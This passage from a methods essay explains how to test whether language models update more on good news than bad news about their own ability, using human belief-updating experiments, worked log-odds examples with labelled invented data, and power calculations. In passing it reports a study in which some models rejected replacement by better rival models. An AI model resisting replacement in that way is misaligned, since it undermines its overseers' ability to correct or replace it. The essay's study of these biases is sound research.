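Among people who had read that IQ tests matter, β_H was 0.796 and β_L was 0.477. Among those who had read that they don't, the coefficients were 0.642 and 0.619. The difference between the two groups' gaps, D, is about 0.30 (p = 0.025), four times the gap in the original experiment. Priors can't easily explain this difference, because participants stated them before reading the articles and the two groups' priors were similar.

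The result is less secure than that p-value suggests. Drobner and Goerg's working paper reports that D falls to 0.26 (p = 0.048) after excluding people who updated in the wrong direction, and to 0.21 (p = 0.163) after also excluding those who never updated. But these exclusions may remove part of the bias itself, since only the group that had read that IQ tests matter updated in the wrong direction more often after bad news.

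The 194 people who received one good and one bad signal, which cancel, give a further reason for caution. The published coefficients imply that those who thought the test mattered should have ended up about 4 points more confident than the others. The actual difference was 0.6 points, with a standard error of 2.1. The shortfall could be due to chance, but the result is weaker support than one would hope for. Most of the difference in final beliefs came from people with two good signals.

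People also protected their self-image by playing down their effort. The more bad signals they received, the less effort they said they had put into the test, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores.

### Real and hypothetical news

Kozakiewicz (2024), in *Belief-Based Utility and Signal Interpretation*, changed only whether the news was real, keeping the test and its importance the same. Participants in Bonn took an IQ test and divided 100 points among ten possible ranks, with 1 the best, according to how likely they thought each was. They then learned about two boxes of ten balls. Box 1 held the numbers 1 to 10, while every ball in Box 2 carried the participant's true rank. A computer picked a box at random and drew one ball, and the participant estimated the chance that it came from Box 2.

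Someone who assigns probability p to a rank and then sees that rank should answer p/(p + 0.1). If p is 30%, the answer is 75%. Participants received an explanation of this reasoning and on-screen help with the ratios, so arithmetic errors should have affected their answers less than usual.

The analysis includes 301 people who saw a real ball and 101 who instead considered all ten numbers in turn and said what they would believe after each. To keep the groups comparable, the first group also had to look through all ten possibilities before the draw.

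After allowing for what Bayes' rule implied, people who drew a 1, 2 or 3 thought it 9.9 points more likely that the ball showed their true rank than people who drew a worse number did. In the hypothetical group, who judged the numbers in advance, the difference was −0.3 points. The estimated effect of receiving good news, from a direct comparison of the groups, was 10.1 points (p = 0.029). So people in the hypothetical group would probably have favoured the good numbers if they had actually drawn them.

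The main estimate includes only the 173 of 301 people who received a number they had thought possible. When the number was at least two ranks from any they had considered possible, the effect reversed, and people became more sceptical of good news when they actually received it. Kozakiewicz suggests that such news seemed too good to be true. Testing a model on quizzes where its prior is near zero could produce the same reversal.

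Kozakiewicz objects that robot controls change too much at once, since people learn about a different object and often start from a probability they were given. Hypothetical news avoids both problems, but it assumes that the bias needs an emotional reaction, which imagined news doesn't provoke. That is plausible for people, but a language model might have picked up a habit of favouring good news from text, which could affect real and hypothetical messages equally. D would then be zero even though the model was biased about itself, so hypothetical news is a poor main control for models, though still a useful extra test.

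### Controls for a model

A model's quiz answers are text, so the experimenter can show it the same answers and attribute them to another system. The quiz questions, the answers and the robots that deliver the signals stay the same, and the last question becomes "What is the probability that its score is in the top half?" This matches the two conditions more closely than any human experiment can.

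If the other system has a real name, its reputation becomes part of the evidence. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) describes a similar problem in early studies of whether models prefer their own writing, which did not separate that preference from real differences in quality. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the raw scores of ten recent models differed widely. Kimi K2.6 scored its own material 1.09 points above other models', while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own 0.90 points below. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences.

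Models may also react to who made a rival. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models whether a competitor should replace them. Some accepted upgrades from their own product line but rejected better models from other companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead accepted nearly any challenger, including some with lower test scores. Calling the rival only "another AI model" avoids associations with its maker, although a model might assume that an unnamed rival is weak. Running both the named and unnamed versions shows whether the name matters.

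The priors also have to match. If a model's prior is 80% for its own answers and 50% for a stranger's, rounding to the nearest 5% is enough to produce a D of about −0.34. The experimenter should compare quizzes on which the two measured priors are close, much as Mobius and colleagues gave each student a robot with a similar starting probability.

A neutral urn removes AI systems from the problem altogether. The prompt might say:

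> A computer chose the blue urn with a probability of 60% and the green urn otherwise. One of two robots will tell you which urn it chose.

The rest of the prompt describes the robots as before. Castagnetti and Schmacker used a random number for the same purpose, and Eil and Rao also had a neutral task. The urn's weakness is that its prompt states the prior, which gives the model a complete textbook problem. The model may calculate the answer there but judge its own quiz more loosely. If a gap between good and bad news appears on the quiz but not with the urn, the cause could therefore be the missing prior rather than the fact that the model is judging itself. The other system's quiz is the better comparison on that point.

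To copy Drobner and Goerg, the experimenter varies how important the prompt makes the quiz sound. In their Munich experiment, people read the article after giving their priors, so any direct effect of the article on their confidence would have looked like a response to the first signal. With saved conversations, the experimenter can put the description before the question in every copy, including the ones that measure the prior. To check that the description worked, the experimenter should also ask some copies that received no signal how much the quiz matters.

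The last of these controls reverses the meaning of a high score. The experimenter could rank the same 20 models by number of mistakes, so that the "top half" contains the ten that made the most. "Your score is in the top half" is then bad news, but it still contains the word "top" and raises the probability the model has to state.

Here u is the model's extra response to upward signals and g is its extra response to good news. Upward signals outweigh downward ones by u + g on the ordinary quiz and by u − g on the ranking by mistakes. If these gaps are 0.12 and 0.04, then u is 0.08 and g is 0.04, so two thirds of the apparent optimism on the quiz was a preference for higher numbers. The same calculation for another system's answers gives a second value of g, and the difference between the two values is the best measure of whether the model favours good news about itself specifically.

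Mistakes in counting are a better choice than a trait such as dishonesty or flattery, because developers train models to talk about those traits in particular ways. A model that readily admits to flattery may be repeating a trained answer.

### Changing who the model is

All the controls so far change what the news is about. A control can also keep the news the same and change the model's identity, which was impossible with the students.

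Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, found a control condition partly by accident. They gave models lists of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked them to write one of two AI names after each. On the public ChatGPT website, GPT-4o's answers favoured GPT over Gemini 98% of the time. Through the programming interface that developers use, the figure was 53%, no better than chance. The researchers suspected that this version had no information about which model it was, because it lacked the hidden instruction that begins conversations on the website.

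The researchers then added one line telling the model its identity. Its answers favoured GPT over Gemini 94% of the time when the line said it was ChatGPT, and 0.2% of the time when the line said it was Gemini. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed less. Its answers favoured Gemini over GPT 99% of the time under its real name and 56% of the time when it was told it was ChatGPT. The effect also appeared with Kingo, an invented AI system, so it didn't depend on anything the models had learned about the name.

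The assigned identity also affected judgements with more at stake. GPT-4o rated a job candidate who praised GPT at 5.17 out of 7 and one who praised Gemini at 4.98. When told it was Gemini, it rated the same candidates at 5.05 and 5.12. The models significantly favoured the option that matched their assigned identity in 20 of 24 such comparisons, which covered job candidates, security software and medical chatbots.

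Lehr and colleagues considered two simpler explanations for the preferences. One was that a model favours a name just because it has seen it, but "You are not ChatGPT" didn't have the same effect as "You are ChatGPT". The other was that the models were playing a part. Telling them to be neutral and unbiased hardly changed the preferences, but this is weaker evidence, because a model could keep playing ChatGPT while trying to be fair. Whether the models were playing a part matters less in practice, since companies routinely give models an identity with instructions like "You are ChatGPT".

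These were tests of association and judgement, so they don't show that an assigned identity changes how a model updates. But the method is easy to adapt. The experimenter shows the model a set of quiz answers from a system with an invented name, such as Kestrel, and gives it the signal "Kestrel's score is in the top half." Half the prompts begin with "You are Kestrel" and the rest with "You are Osprey." The prompts differ by only one word, but the signal is news about the model itself in the first condition and about another system in the second.

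This works only if the model accepts the name. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were easily confused about their identity and would even agree that they were a version of Claude, but newer models may be harder to confuse. The experimenter can check by asking the model at the end whose answers it was judging. The prompt should also use "you" to mean the same thing in every copy, rather than describing Kestrel as a character in some and as a set of stored weights in others. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) found that which interventions a model resists depends on what it has been told it is.

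If the budget covers only two controls, the best choices are probably the same answers credited to an unnamed system and the ranking by mistakes, both run for each set of answers. The table lists each condition with the main alternative explanation it helps rule out.

| Condition | Alternative explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Same answers, credited to another named model | The model favours good news about any AI system's quiz |
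| Same answers, credited to an unnamed system | The other model's reputation or maker caused the difference |
| Neutral urn with the same numbers | The model weighs the two kinds of signal unevenly whatever the subject |
| Same quiz, described as unimportant | The gap comes from the quiz or the signals and has nothing to do with how much the result matters |
| Ranking by mistakes, where a high score is unwelcome | The model favours higher numbers or the word "top" |
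| Hypothetical messages about the model's own result | The model would judge the two messages unevenly even without receiving them |
| Same text, with the model's identity reassigned | Something about the answers or the named system, other than its being "you", caused the gap |

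## Estimating the asymmetry

The experimenter calculates β_H and β_L for each condition from the updating equation and three percentages per quiz: the prior, the estimate after good news and the estimate after bad news. They can then subtract the control's gap from the gap for the model's own quiz.

### From percentages to coefficients

The data in this example are invented. A model has taken six quizzes, and the signals are right 75% of the time. The experimenter has continued each saved conversation many times with no signal, many times with good news and many times with bad news. The experimenter has then averaged the answers in log odds and converted the averages back to percentages.

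| Quiz | Prior | After good news | After bad news | L(prior) | L(good) | L(bad) | Midpoint | Half-gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 54% | 19% | −0.847 | 0.160 | −1.450 | −0.645 | 0.805 |
| 2 | 40% | 61% | 28% | −0.405 | 0.447 | −0.944 | −0.249 | 0.696 |
| 3 | 50% | 72% | 33% | 0.000 | 0.944 | −0.708 | 0.118 | 0.826 |
| 4 | 60% | 76% | 42% | 0.405 | 1.153 | −0.323 | 0.415 | 0.738 |
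| 5 | 70% | 85% | 54% | 0.847 | 1.735 | 0.160 | 0.947 | 0.787 |
| 6 | 80% | 89% | 64% | 1.386 | 2.091 | 0.575 | 1.333 | 0.758 |
| Mean | | | | 0.231 | 1.088 | −0.448 | 0.320 | 0.768 |

The midpoint is the average of L(good) and L(bad), and the half-gap is half the distance between them. Taking the same average and half-difference of the updating equation for good and bad news gives two simpler equations:

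midpoint = δ · L(prior) + (β_H − β_L) · (ln 3)/2

half-gap = (β_H + β_L) · (ln 3)/2

If we plot the midpoints against the priors and fit a straight line, the slope is δ. The line's height at a prior of 50% (zero in log odds) shows the asymmetry, and it is zero for a model that treats good and bad news alike.

To find the slope, take each prior's distance from the mean prior (0.231) and multiply it by the same quiz's midpoint's distance from the mean midpoint (0.320). The six products add up to 3.023. The squared distances of the priors from their mean add up to 3.366, so δ is 3.023/3.366, or 0.898. The height at zero is 0.320 − 0.898 × 0.231 = 0.113. Then:

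β_H = (0.768 + 0.113)/1.099 = 0.80

β_L = (0.768 − 0.113)/1.099 = 0.60

An ordinary regression on all 12 posteriors gives the same three numbers. This invented model keeps about 90% of its prior, updates too little on both kinds of news, and gives good news 0.20 more weight than bad.

The confidence interval depends on how far the midpoints lie from the line. The six distances are 0.003, 0.003, 0.006, −0.062, 0.074 and −0.024, and their squares add up to 0.0099. Dividing by 4 (six quizzes minus the two numbers that define the line) and taking the square root gives 0.050. The standard error of the height at zero is

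0.050 × √(1/6 + 0.231²/3.366) = 0.021.

Multiplying this by 2/ln 3 gives a standard error of 0.039 for the asymmetry. With only six quizzes, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors each way instead of the usual 1.96, so it runs from 0.10 to 0.31.

Adding a separate constant for each quiz, a common practice with repeated measurements, would be a mistake in this design. The constants would absorb the midpoints and leave only the half-gaps, which contain the sum of β_H and β_L but not the difference.

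### How percentages mislead

In the example, the model's estimate rises by an average of 17.8 percentage points after good news and falls by 15.0 after bad news. A perfect Bayesian's estimate, starting from the same six priors, would rise by 21.6 points and fall by 23.3. The raw gap of 2.8 points therefore understates the model's optimism, because a perfect Bayesian would have updated more on the bad news than on the good.

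The distortion grows towards the ends of the scale. From a prior of 80%, a perfect Bayesian rises about 12 points on good news and falls about 23 on bad, so a model that starts out confident and weighs both kinds of news equally would look strongly pessimistic.

This also happens in experiments on people. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux (2017), in *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, asked 27 people to estimate their risk of 80 misfortunes, such as cancer and car theft, before and after hearing how common each one was. Their estimates moved 7.5 points on average after good news and 6.5 after bad, a gap of about 1 point. The researchers calculated that under Bayes' rule the same people's estimates would have moved 11.0 points after good news and 12.0 after bad. The actual changes fell short of these by 3.5 and 5.5 points, a gap of about 2 points, which is twice the raw gap.

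### When the prior gets too little weight

Working in log odds removes the problem with percentages, but a second problem arises if the experimenter assumes that δ is 1. Suppose a model responds fully and equally to good and bad news but keeps only 80% of its prior. At a prior of 80%, L(prior) is 1.386, of which the model keeps 1.109. Good news takes it to 2.208 (90%) and bad news to 0.010 (just over 50%). From the original 1.386, these are moves of 0.82 up and 1.38 down. Dividing these by ln 3 gives an apparent β_H of 0.75 and an apparent β_L of 1.25.

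At a prior of 20% the two figures swap, and the same model looks like an optimist. In general, fixing δ at 1 adds a false asymmetry of

−2 · (1 − δ) · L(prior)/ln 3.

Fixing δ at 1 is a common simplification. *Fooling Yourself* (2026), a study of how narratives shape beliefs, does this in one of the updating rules it fits. Mobius and colleagues did it when they compared students' updating about themselves and about a robot, because their estimates of δ weren't reliably different from 1. This probably caused little error, because each robot started with nearly the same probability as its student. If δ was also the same for both, the false asymmetry cancels when one gap is subtracted from the other. In the invented example, fixing δ at 1 would have lowered the estimated asymmetry from 0.20 to 0.16.

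Estimating δ solves the problem only if the priors are spread around 50%. If the six priors had run from 70% to 90%, the experimenter would have had to extend the line a long way to reach 50%, and the confidence interval would have been about three times as wide for the same scatter.

Barron's comparison of mirror-image situations is a useful check that needs no value of δ and works in percentages as well as log odds. The model that keeps 80% of its prior moves up 10 points on good news when it starts at 80%, and down 10 points on bad news when it starts at 20%, so the comparison correctly classifies it as even-handed. Mobius and colleagues compared students this way, grouping them into ten-point bands of prior belief, and found larger moves after good news, in line with their regression.

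### A study of clinical judgement

Both problems affect how to interpret *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, an October 2026 study in which models reacted more to a patient's decline than to improvement. The researchers used 4,545 moments from intensive-care records. For each one, they kept the patient's earlier state and Qwen3-8B's earlier estimate of the risk that the patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours, then invented new measurements that were better or worse. To create strong evidence, for example, they changed the breathing rate by 14 breaths a minute and blood oxygen saturation by 7 percentage points.

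The researchers also adjusted for how far each estimate could move. They divided each rise by the distance to 100% and each fall by the distance to zero, then subtracted the second fraction from the first.

| Evidence | Rise after decline (points) | Fall after improvement (points) | Gap (points) | Gap after correcting for room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 16.4 | 11.7 | 4.8 | −0.030 |
| Moderate | 30.9 | 18.7 | 12.1 | 0.061 |
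| Strong | 45.2 | 25.6 | 19.7 | 0.158 |

The correction reverses the gap for subtle evidence, but it introduces its own distortion. With signals that are 75% accurate, a perfect Bayesian who starts at 80% moves 62% of the way to 100% when updating upward and 29% of the way to 0% when updating downward, which gives a score of 0.33. The score is −0.33 for a starting estimate of 20%, and it is zero only at 50%.

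Strong evidence of decline raised the model's estimates by 45 points on average, and none could exceed 100%, so its earlier estimates must have averaged below 55%. If most were below 50%, an even-handed updater would show a positive gap in points and a negative gap after the correction. The results for subtle evidence follow this pattern, so neither figure in that row is good evidence of bias.

The result for strong evidence is harder to dismiss. When the researchers divided the cases into four groups by the earlier estimate, the corrected gap was 0.324 in the lowest group, where an even-handed updater should score below zero. It was between 0.036 and 0.067 in the other groups. A small positive score in the highest group does not indicate bias, so the evidence for a real asymmetry comes mostly from patients whose earlier estimates were low.

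Those are also the patients for whom neglecting the prior would create a false asymmetry. In another experiment in the study, changing only the earlier estimate in the prompt from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by just 26 points, which corresponds to a δ of about 0.24 around the middle of the scale. Such a low weight pulls low estimates upwards whatever the new evidence is, which exaggerates rises and shrinks falls. It may still be sensible here, because the prompt also contained the patient's current measurements.

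The good and bad evidence may not have been equally strong either. The researchers kept all measurements within physiological limits. A patient with an oxygen saturation of 97% can fall by 7 points but rise by only 3, so some of the "strong" improvements must have been weaker than the declines they were paired with. That would also help explain why the gap grew with the strength of the evidence. Fitting the updating equation to the individual cases, with δ free, would correct for the neglected prior but not for this mismatch, which could be avoided by using a signal of stated accuracy.

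### Signals that cancel

The simplest test for asymmetry, which needs no regression, is to check whether a model's estimate returns to its starting value after equal numbers of good and bad signals of the same accuracy. It should, just as the beliefs of the 224 students in the original experiment should have.

It works on any scale, because an estimate that hasn't changed in log odds hasn't changed in percentages either. It also works if the model discounts the stated accuracy. A model that treats every 75% signal as if it were right only 60% of the time will move less at each step, but it should still end up at its prior. With two signals of each kind and a δ of 1, the final estimate differs from the prior by 2 · (β_H − β_L) · ln 3 in log odds. An asymmetry of 0.07, the size found in students, would move a model from 50% to almost 54%.

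A δ below 1 makes estimates drift towards 50%. To measure this drift, the experimenter can send other copies of the model four irrelevant messages and ask for an estimate after each, as in the main test. The priors should still be balanced around 50%, in case the drift is stronger when the messages contain real news.

Order also matters because a model with a low δ gives later signals more weight than earlier ones. Averaging over all six orderings of two good and two bad signals gives both kinds of news the same average position. If the experimenter draws honest signals at random, about 21% of four-signal sequences will have two of each, so getting 100 balanced sequences takes about 470 attempts.

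Two good and two bad messages cancel so obviously that a language model might just repeat its prior. Using signals of different accuracy can make the cancellation less obvious. A signal that is right 90% of the time multiplies or divides the odds by nine, as much as two signals that are each right 75% of the time. Two good signals at 75% should therefore cancel one bad signal at 90%. The experimenter should also run the reverse, with two weak bad signals and one strong good one, and average the two results. Otherwise a model that underreacts to strong evidence would look optimistic.

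### Noise in the reported priors

When a model states a prior of 60%, the belief it actually updates may be closer to 55% or 65%. Random errors of this kind flatten the line through the midpoints and make δ look too small. Suppose the true priors have a standard deviation of 0.8 in log odds and each stated prior has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.4. The regression then multiplies δ by

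0.8²/(0.8² + 0.4²) = 0.8.

Fixing δ at 0.8 would make a model that keeps its whole prior seem to neglect a fifth of it. If the priors centred on 70%, this alone would create a false asymmetry of 0.31 in favour of good news. Fixing δ at 1 when it is really 0.8 has the opposite effect and makes a confident model look pessimistic. With priors centred on 50%, neither error affects the average asymmetry.

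The easiest remedy with a language model is to average repeated reports of the prior. Ten independent reports per quiz would raise the factor in this example from 0.8 to 0.98.

Experimenters who can't ask the same person ten times use an instrument, something that shifts the prior but is unrelated to the reporting error. Mobius and colleagues used the difficulty of the quiz version, measured by other students' average score. Suppose the average prior is 0.60 in log odds after easy quizzes and −0.20 after hard ones, while the average midpoints are 0.82 and 0.10. The priors differ by 0.80 and the midpoints by 0.72, so δ is 0.72/0.80 = 0.9. Individual reporting errors average out within each group.

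Barron had an even better instrument, because the experiment assigned the priors and the correct probability was known at every step. Ordinary regression gave estimates of δ between 0.86 and 0.93, and using the instrument raised the estimate to about 0.99, so the apparent neglect of priors was mostly a statistical error.

Neglect of the prior can also be real. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, Chan, Charness and colleagues (2025) showed 118 people grids of black and white squares, with the share of white squares as the prior. Some grids appeared for a quarter of a second and others for up to 30 seconds. Using the true share as the instrument, they estimated a weight on the prior of 0.76 after the short viewing and 0.88 after the longer one. A model that is unsure of its own ability might neglect its prior for a similar reason.

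Quiz difficulty may be a poor instrument for language models. An instrument has to change the prior, but the small models Ghosh and colleagues tested stayed nearly certain even on questions they mostly got wrong. It must also affect the posterior only through the prior, which is doubtful when the questions are still in the conversation and the model can work through them again. A better choice is to randomly split the repeated reports of each prior into two halves and use one as the instrument for the other, since their random errors are unrelated.

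### Wrong-way moves and answers of 0% or 100%

Researchers often drop answers that move the wrong way, assuming the person misread the signal. But some of these answers combine a small response with noise, and dropping them while keeping the answers that noise pushed the right way raises both coefficients, especially the smaller one.

Suppose the true β_H is 0.40, the true β_L is 0.30, and individual moves vary with a standard deviation of 0.4 in log odds. Then about 14% of moves after good news and 20% after bad news go the wrong way. Excluding them raises the estimates to 0.49 and 0.43 and shrinks the asymmetry from 0.10 to 0.06. This may partly explain why the asymmetry in the Aarhus experiment disappeared after such exclusions.

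Chan and colleagues kept wrong-way moves, about 27% of the data, in their main analysis and found similar results without them. Barron dropped participants with more than five wrong-way moves out of 25, as well as the remaining participants' wrong-way rounds, and also found that the exclusions made little difference. With a language model, the experimenter can average the repeated answers first, which leaves few wrong-way moves, and then keep all of those that remain. The number of individual wrong-way answers after each kind of news is still worth reporting, because a model that often confuses "top" and "bottom" has a different problem from one that responds weakly.

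Answers of 0% and 100% are a bigger problem for the calculation because their log odds are infinite. Chan and colleagues lost 267 of 2,360 observations from their regressions because of undefined values. Mobius and colleagues excluded students who gave such answers, but found almost identical results when they added back those students' usable rounds. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux avoided the problem by allowing only answers from 1% to 99%.

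Dropping these answers biases the estimate, because most answers of 100% come after good news and leaving them out removes the strongest responses to it. If only a few of a model's repeated answers are 0% or 100%, the experimenter can replace the average with the median, which stays finite as long as more than half of the answers are strictly between 0% and 100%. Giving only one signal also helps keep answers away from these extremes. A perfect Bayesian with a prior between 20% and 80% then ends up between 8% and 92%, but four good signals in a row would take it from 80% to 99.7%.

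### Thousands of answers from one model

If an experimenter continues 40 saved conversations 50 times each after good news, they have 2,000 answers. These aren't 2,000 independent pieces of evidence, because all 50 answers about one quiz depend on the same questions and the same earlier replies. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, gives the standard formula for the loss of information:

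design effect = 1 + ρ · (n − 1),

where n is the number of answers per quiz and ρ is the correlation between answers about the same quiz. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 25.5. The 2,000 answers are then worth about 78 independent ones, and a calculation that ignored this would give a standard error five times too small.

The error can be even larger. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit. For one of its measurements, counting every answer separately would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold.

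Calling each answer a "participant" is also wrong because answers from fresh conversations with one model, even if they are independent draws from its range of possible answers, aren't independent in the way that different people's answers are (*From Prompts to Constructs*, 2025). *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls this mistake pseudoreplication and recommends choosing the unit of analysis according to the conclusion the researcher wants to draw.

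To conclude that one model favours good news when it reads one particular prompt, the experimenter needs many quizzes and should use the quiz as the unit of analysis. The worked example follows this rule by using six midpoints rather than hundreds of answers. A more flexible method is to draw quizzes at random with replacement, estimate the asymmetry again, and repeat this thousands of times to see how much the estimate varies. The clinical study did this with whole intensive-care stays, because the same patient could contribute several estimates.

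A claim about how the model behaves under any reasonable prompt also needs to be tested with many wordings. *Representation Without Control* (2026) notes that models are sensitive to wording in ways that people aren't. For a claim about language models in general, each model is one subject. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that the usual standard errors need about 50 independent groups. With 11 to 20 models, a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time gives one 8% to 12% of the time. Models from the same developer are also likely to resemble each other, so 20 models may amount to fewer than 20 independent subjects.

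### How many quizzes and wordings

The number of answers is a poor guide to how small an effect an experiment can detect. Barron had more than 1,000 revisions in each group, but they came from at most about 75 people. The experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting an asymmetry only if the asymmetry was at least 0.22 to 0.27.

The table shows what different designs could detect for one model under invented assumptions. The true asymmetry has a standard deviation of 0.15 between quizzes and 0.10 between wordings, and a single answer has a random error of 0.5 in log odds. Every design uses every wording with every quiz and collects 20 answers for each combination: five after good news, five after bad news and ten without a signal. The answers without a signal measure the prior, which needs twice as many answers as each kind of news because it counts twice in the calculation of the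 asymmetry.

| Quizzes | Wordings | Total answers | Standard error of the asymmetry | Smallest asymmetry detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 800 | 0.121 | 0.34 |
| 400 | 1 | 8,000 | 0.102 | 0.29 |
| 40 | 10 | 8,000 | 0.044 | 0.12 |
| 40 | 30 | 24,000 | 0.032 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 30 | 60,000 | 0.025 | 0.07 |

With one wording, running ten times as many quizzes barely reduces the standard error. Spreading the same 8,000 answers across ten wordings cuts it by more than half. An experimenter who uses only one wording also can't see how much the result would change with another, so with 400 quizzes they would calculate a standard error of about 0.02 when the true figure is 0.10. A model with no asymmetry on average across wordings would then appear to have one about two times in three.

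Real values for these assumptions have to come from a pilot, perhaps with ten quizzes and five wordings. *From Prompts to Constructs* warns that effect sizes from one set-up may be a poor guide to another, so the pilot should use the same model and settings as the main experiment. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, can estimate sample sizes by formula or simulation, but it is designed for comparing how many questions two models get right. For β_H and β_L, the experimenter has to write a short simulation:

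1. Choose values for δ, β_H and β_L, and draw random quizzes and wordings that vary as much as those in the pilot.
2. Generate priors and posteriors from the updating equation, add random errors, and round the answers the way the real model does.
3. Run the planned analysis on these artificial answers, including any exclusions, and note whether the confidence interval for the asymmetry leaves out zero.
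4. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often it does.

If the count is below 800, the experiment needs more quizzes or wordings. The experimenter should then run the simulation again with β_H equal to β_L. About 50 of the 1,000 intervals should exclude zero. If 200 do, the planned analysis is producing false asymmetries, perhaps because of rounding, lopsided priors or too few wordings. The experimenter can correct the analysis before collecting real answers.

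## What studies of language models have found so far

No published study appears to have used the full design to test a model's beliefs about its own ability. In the closest studies, models receive feedback on their performance, but not information about how reliable it is or how much it should change their beliefs. The studies that estimate separate responses to good and bad outcomes use slot-machine tasks rather than feedback about the model's own ability.

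### Real successes and failures

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, came closest to testing for asymmetric updating. They offered models contracts to write short Python programs, each of which earned $1 if correct and cost $1 if incorrect. Before each contract, the model read the task, stated its chance of solving it and chose whether to accept. It wrote the program and learned whether it had passed the tests only if it accepted. Each run had nine contracts, and the whole history stayed in the conversation.

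The researchers found 271 tasks that every model could solve and 193 that none could. They built one run for each of the 512 possible orders of nine solvable and unsolvable tasks, so a model that accepted every contract would fail half the time. (For GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, they replaced the few tasks that didn't fit.)

All the models were still overconfident on the ninth contract, with average estimates above 50%. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its estimates somewhat, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, as a model with perfect foresight would. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more on later contracts than on early ones. Claude Opus 4 learned less than any of the Sonnet models.

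Each model accepted nearly every contract for which its stated estimate was above some threshold and refused nearly all others, which is a good reason to take the percentages seriously. But the models were also cautious about losses, so a small drop in the estimate could lead to many more refusals. Counting only the accepted contracts would therefore make it seem that failure had changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's beliefs much more than its stated estimates suggest.

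The instructions told models to take particular care to note contracts they had accepted and failed, because "this indicates that you were overconfident", but gave no matching advice about successes. A model that lowered its estimate after a failure may just have been following the instructions.

### Why the averages can't show an asymmetry

Barkan and colleagues report each model's average estimate for each of the nine contracts. Half the runs began with a solvable task and half with an unsolvable one, so the average for the second contract mixes responses to success with responses to failure.

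Suppose a model initially puts its chance of solving a task at 80%, and holds that view as firmly as if it had already tried nine tasks and solved 7.2 of them. One success would raise its estimate to 82% (8.2 out of 10), while one failure would lower it to 72% (7.2 out of 10). If half the runs start with a success and half with a failure, the average estimate falls to 77%.

GPT-4.1's flat average is compatible with either ignoring both outcomes or giving failures too little weight. A model that ignored both outcomes would stay at 80%. A model that rose to 82% after a success and fell only to 78% after a failure would also average 80%, even though it gave the failure a quarter of the weight it should have.

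A falling average is also ambiguous, because failure is more surprising than success to someone who expects to succeed, and so should change their estimate more. In the example, the correct response to failure is four times as large as the correct response to success in percentage points, and 3.4 times as large in log odds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimates could have fallen if it overweighted failure, weighted both outcomes correctly, or even slightly underweighted failure.

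An estimate that stays above 50% doesn't prove a bias either. After four successes and four failures, the even-handed model in the example would have an estimate of 11.2 out of 17, or 66%. If its first estimate had been based on 90 earlier tasks instead of nine, the new estimate would still be 78%.

Declined contracts distort the averages further. A model that accepts 90% of the tasks it can solve and 70% of those it can't will succeed on 56% of the tasks it accepts. As it becomes more cautious, it also sees fewer successes and failures.

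### What a reanalysis could recover

An analyst could separate the two responses using the individual answers, and the researchers have published the code for generating them. Each solvable task appears in eight or nine runs on average, and each unsolvable one in about 12, at different points and after different outcomes. Comparing a model's estimate for a task with its average estimate for the same task in other runs would remove differences in difficulty.

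The next step would be to regress these differences, in log odds, on the numbers of successes and failures shown to the model so far. The regression should also include the number of declined contracts, in case estimates drift as the conversation gets longer.

This would give the size of each response, but not β_H and β_L. The outcomes were always true, but the models were not given a figure for how well success on one task predicts success on the next. The correct revision therefore depends on how firmly a model held its first estimate, which nobody measured.

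A control condition would partly solve this. The experimenter could show the model another contractor's record on the same tasks and ask for that contractor's chance of succeeding on the next one. Comparing the two sets of responses wouldn't require a benchmark. The new runs should also leave out the warning about overconfidence.

Fang, Zhao and Cheng (2025) also gave models information about their past successes and failures to try to improve their calibration. According to Barkan and colleagues, this information was a summary, so the models received good and bad news together.

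### Confidence that rises without feedback

In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 real software problems that take many steps to fix. After each step, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The Sonnet models gained confidence quickly on problems they went on to solve and more slowly on those they failed.

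This is surprising, because an overconfident model that interprets its progress correctly should usually become less confident on average. Suppose its initial estimate of success is 80% on every problem, but it will solve only half of them. Promising signs appear in 75% of the attempts that will succeed and 25% of those that will fail. By Bayes' rule, its estimate should rise to 92% when the signs appear and fall to 57% when they don't. The signs appear in half of all attempts, so its average estimate should fall to about 75%.

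The Sonnet models showed the opposite pattern, so they probably took their progress to be more promising than it was. Of the results on models' own abilities, this one looks the most like favouring good news. But nobody knows how strong the evidence was at each step, and a model might instead have mistaken a long record of work for progress. The experiment also lacked a control in which the model followed another system's attempt and estimated that system's chance of success.

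In a simpler setting, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AInty*, compared people's and models' confidence before and after they answered trivia questions and interpreted hand-drawn pictures. According to Barkan and colleagues, the models' confidence judgements were typically at least as accurate as people's, but many models were more overconfident after answering than before. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* reported the same pattern. The only new evidence in this comparison is the model's own attempt. The model receives no good or bad news, so the rise in overconfidence can't show whether it would weigh the two differently.

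### Estimates of accuracy by subject

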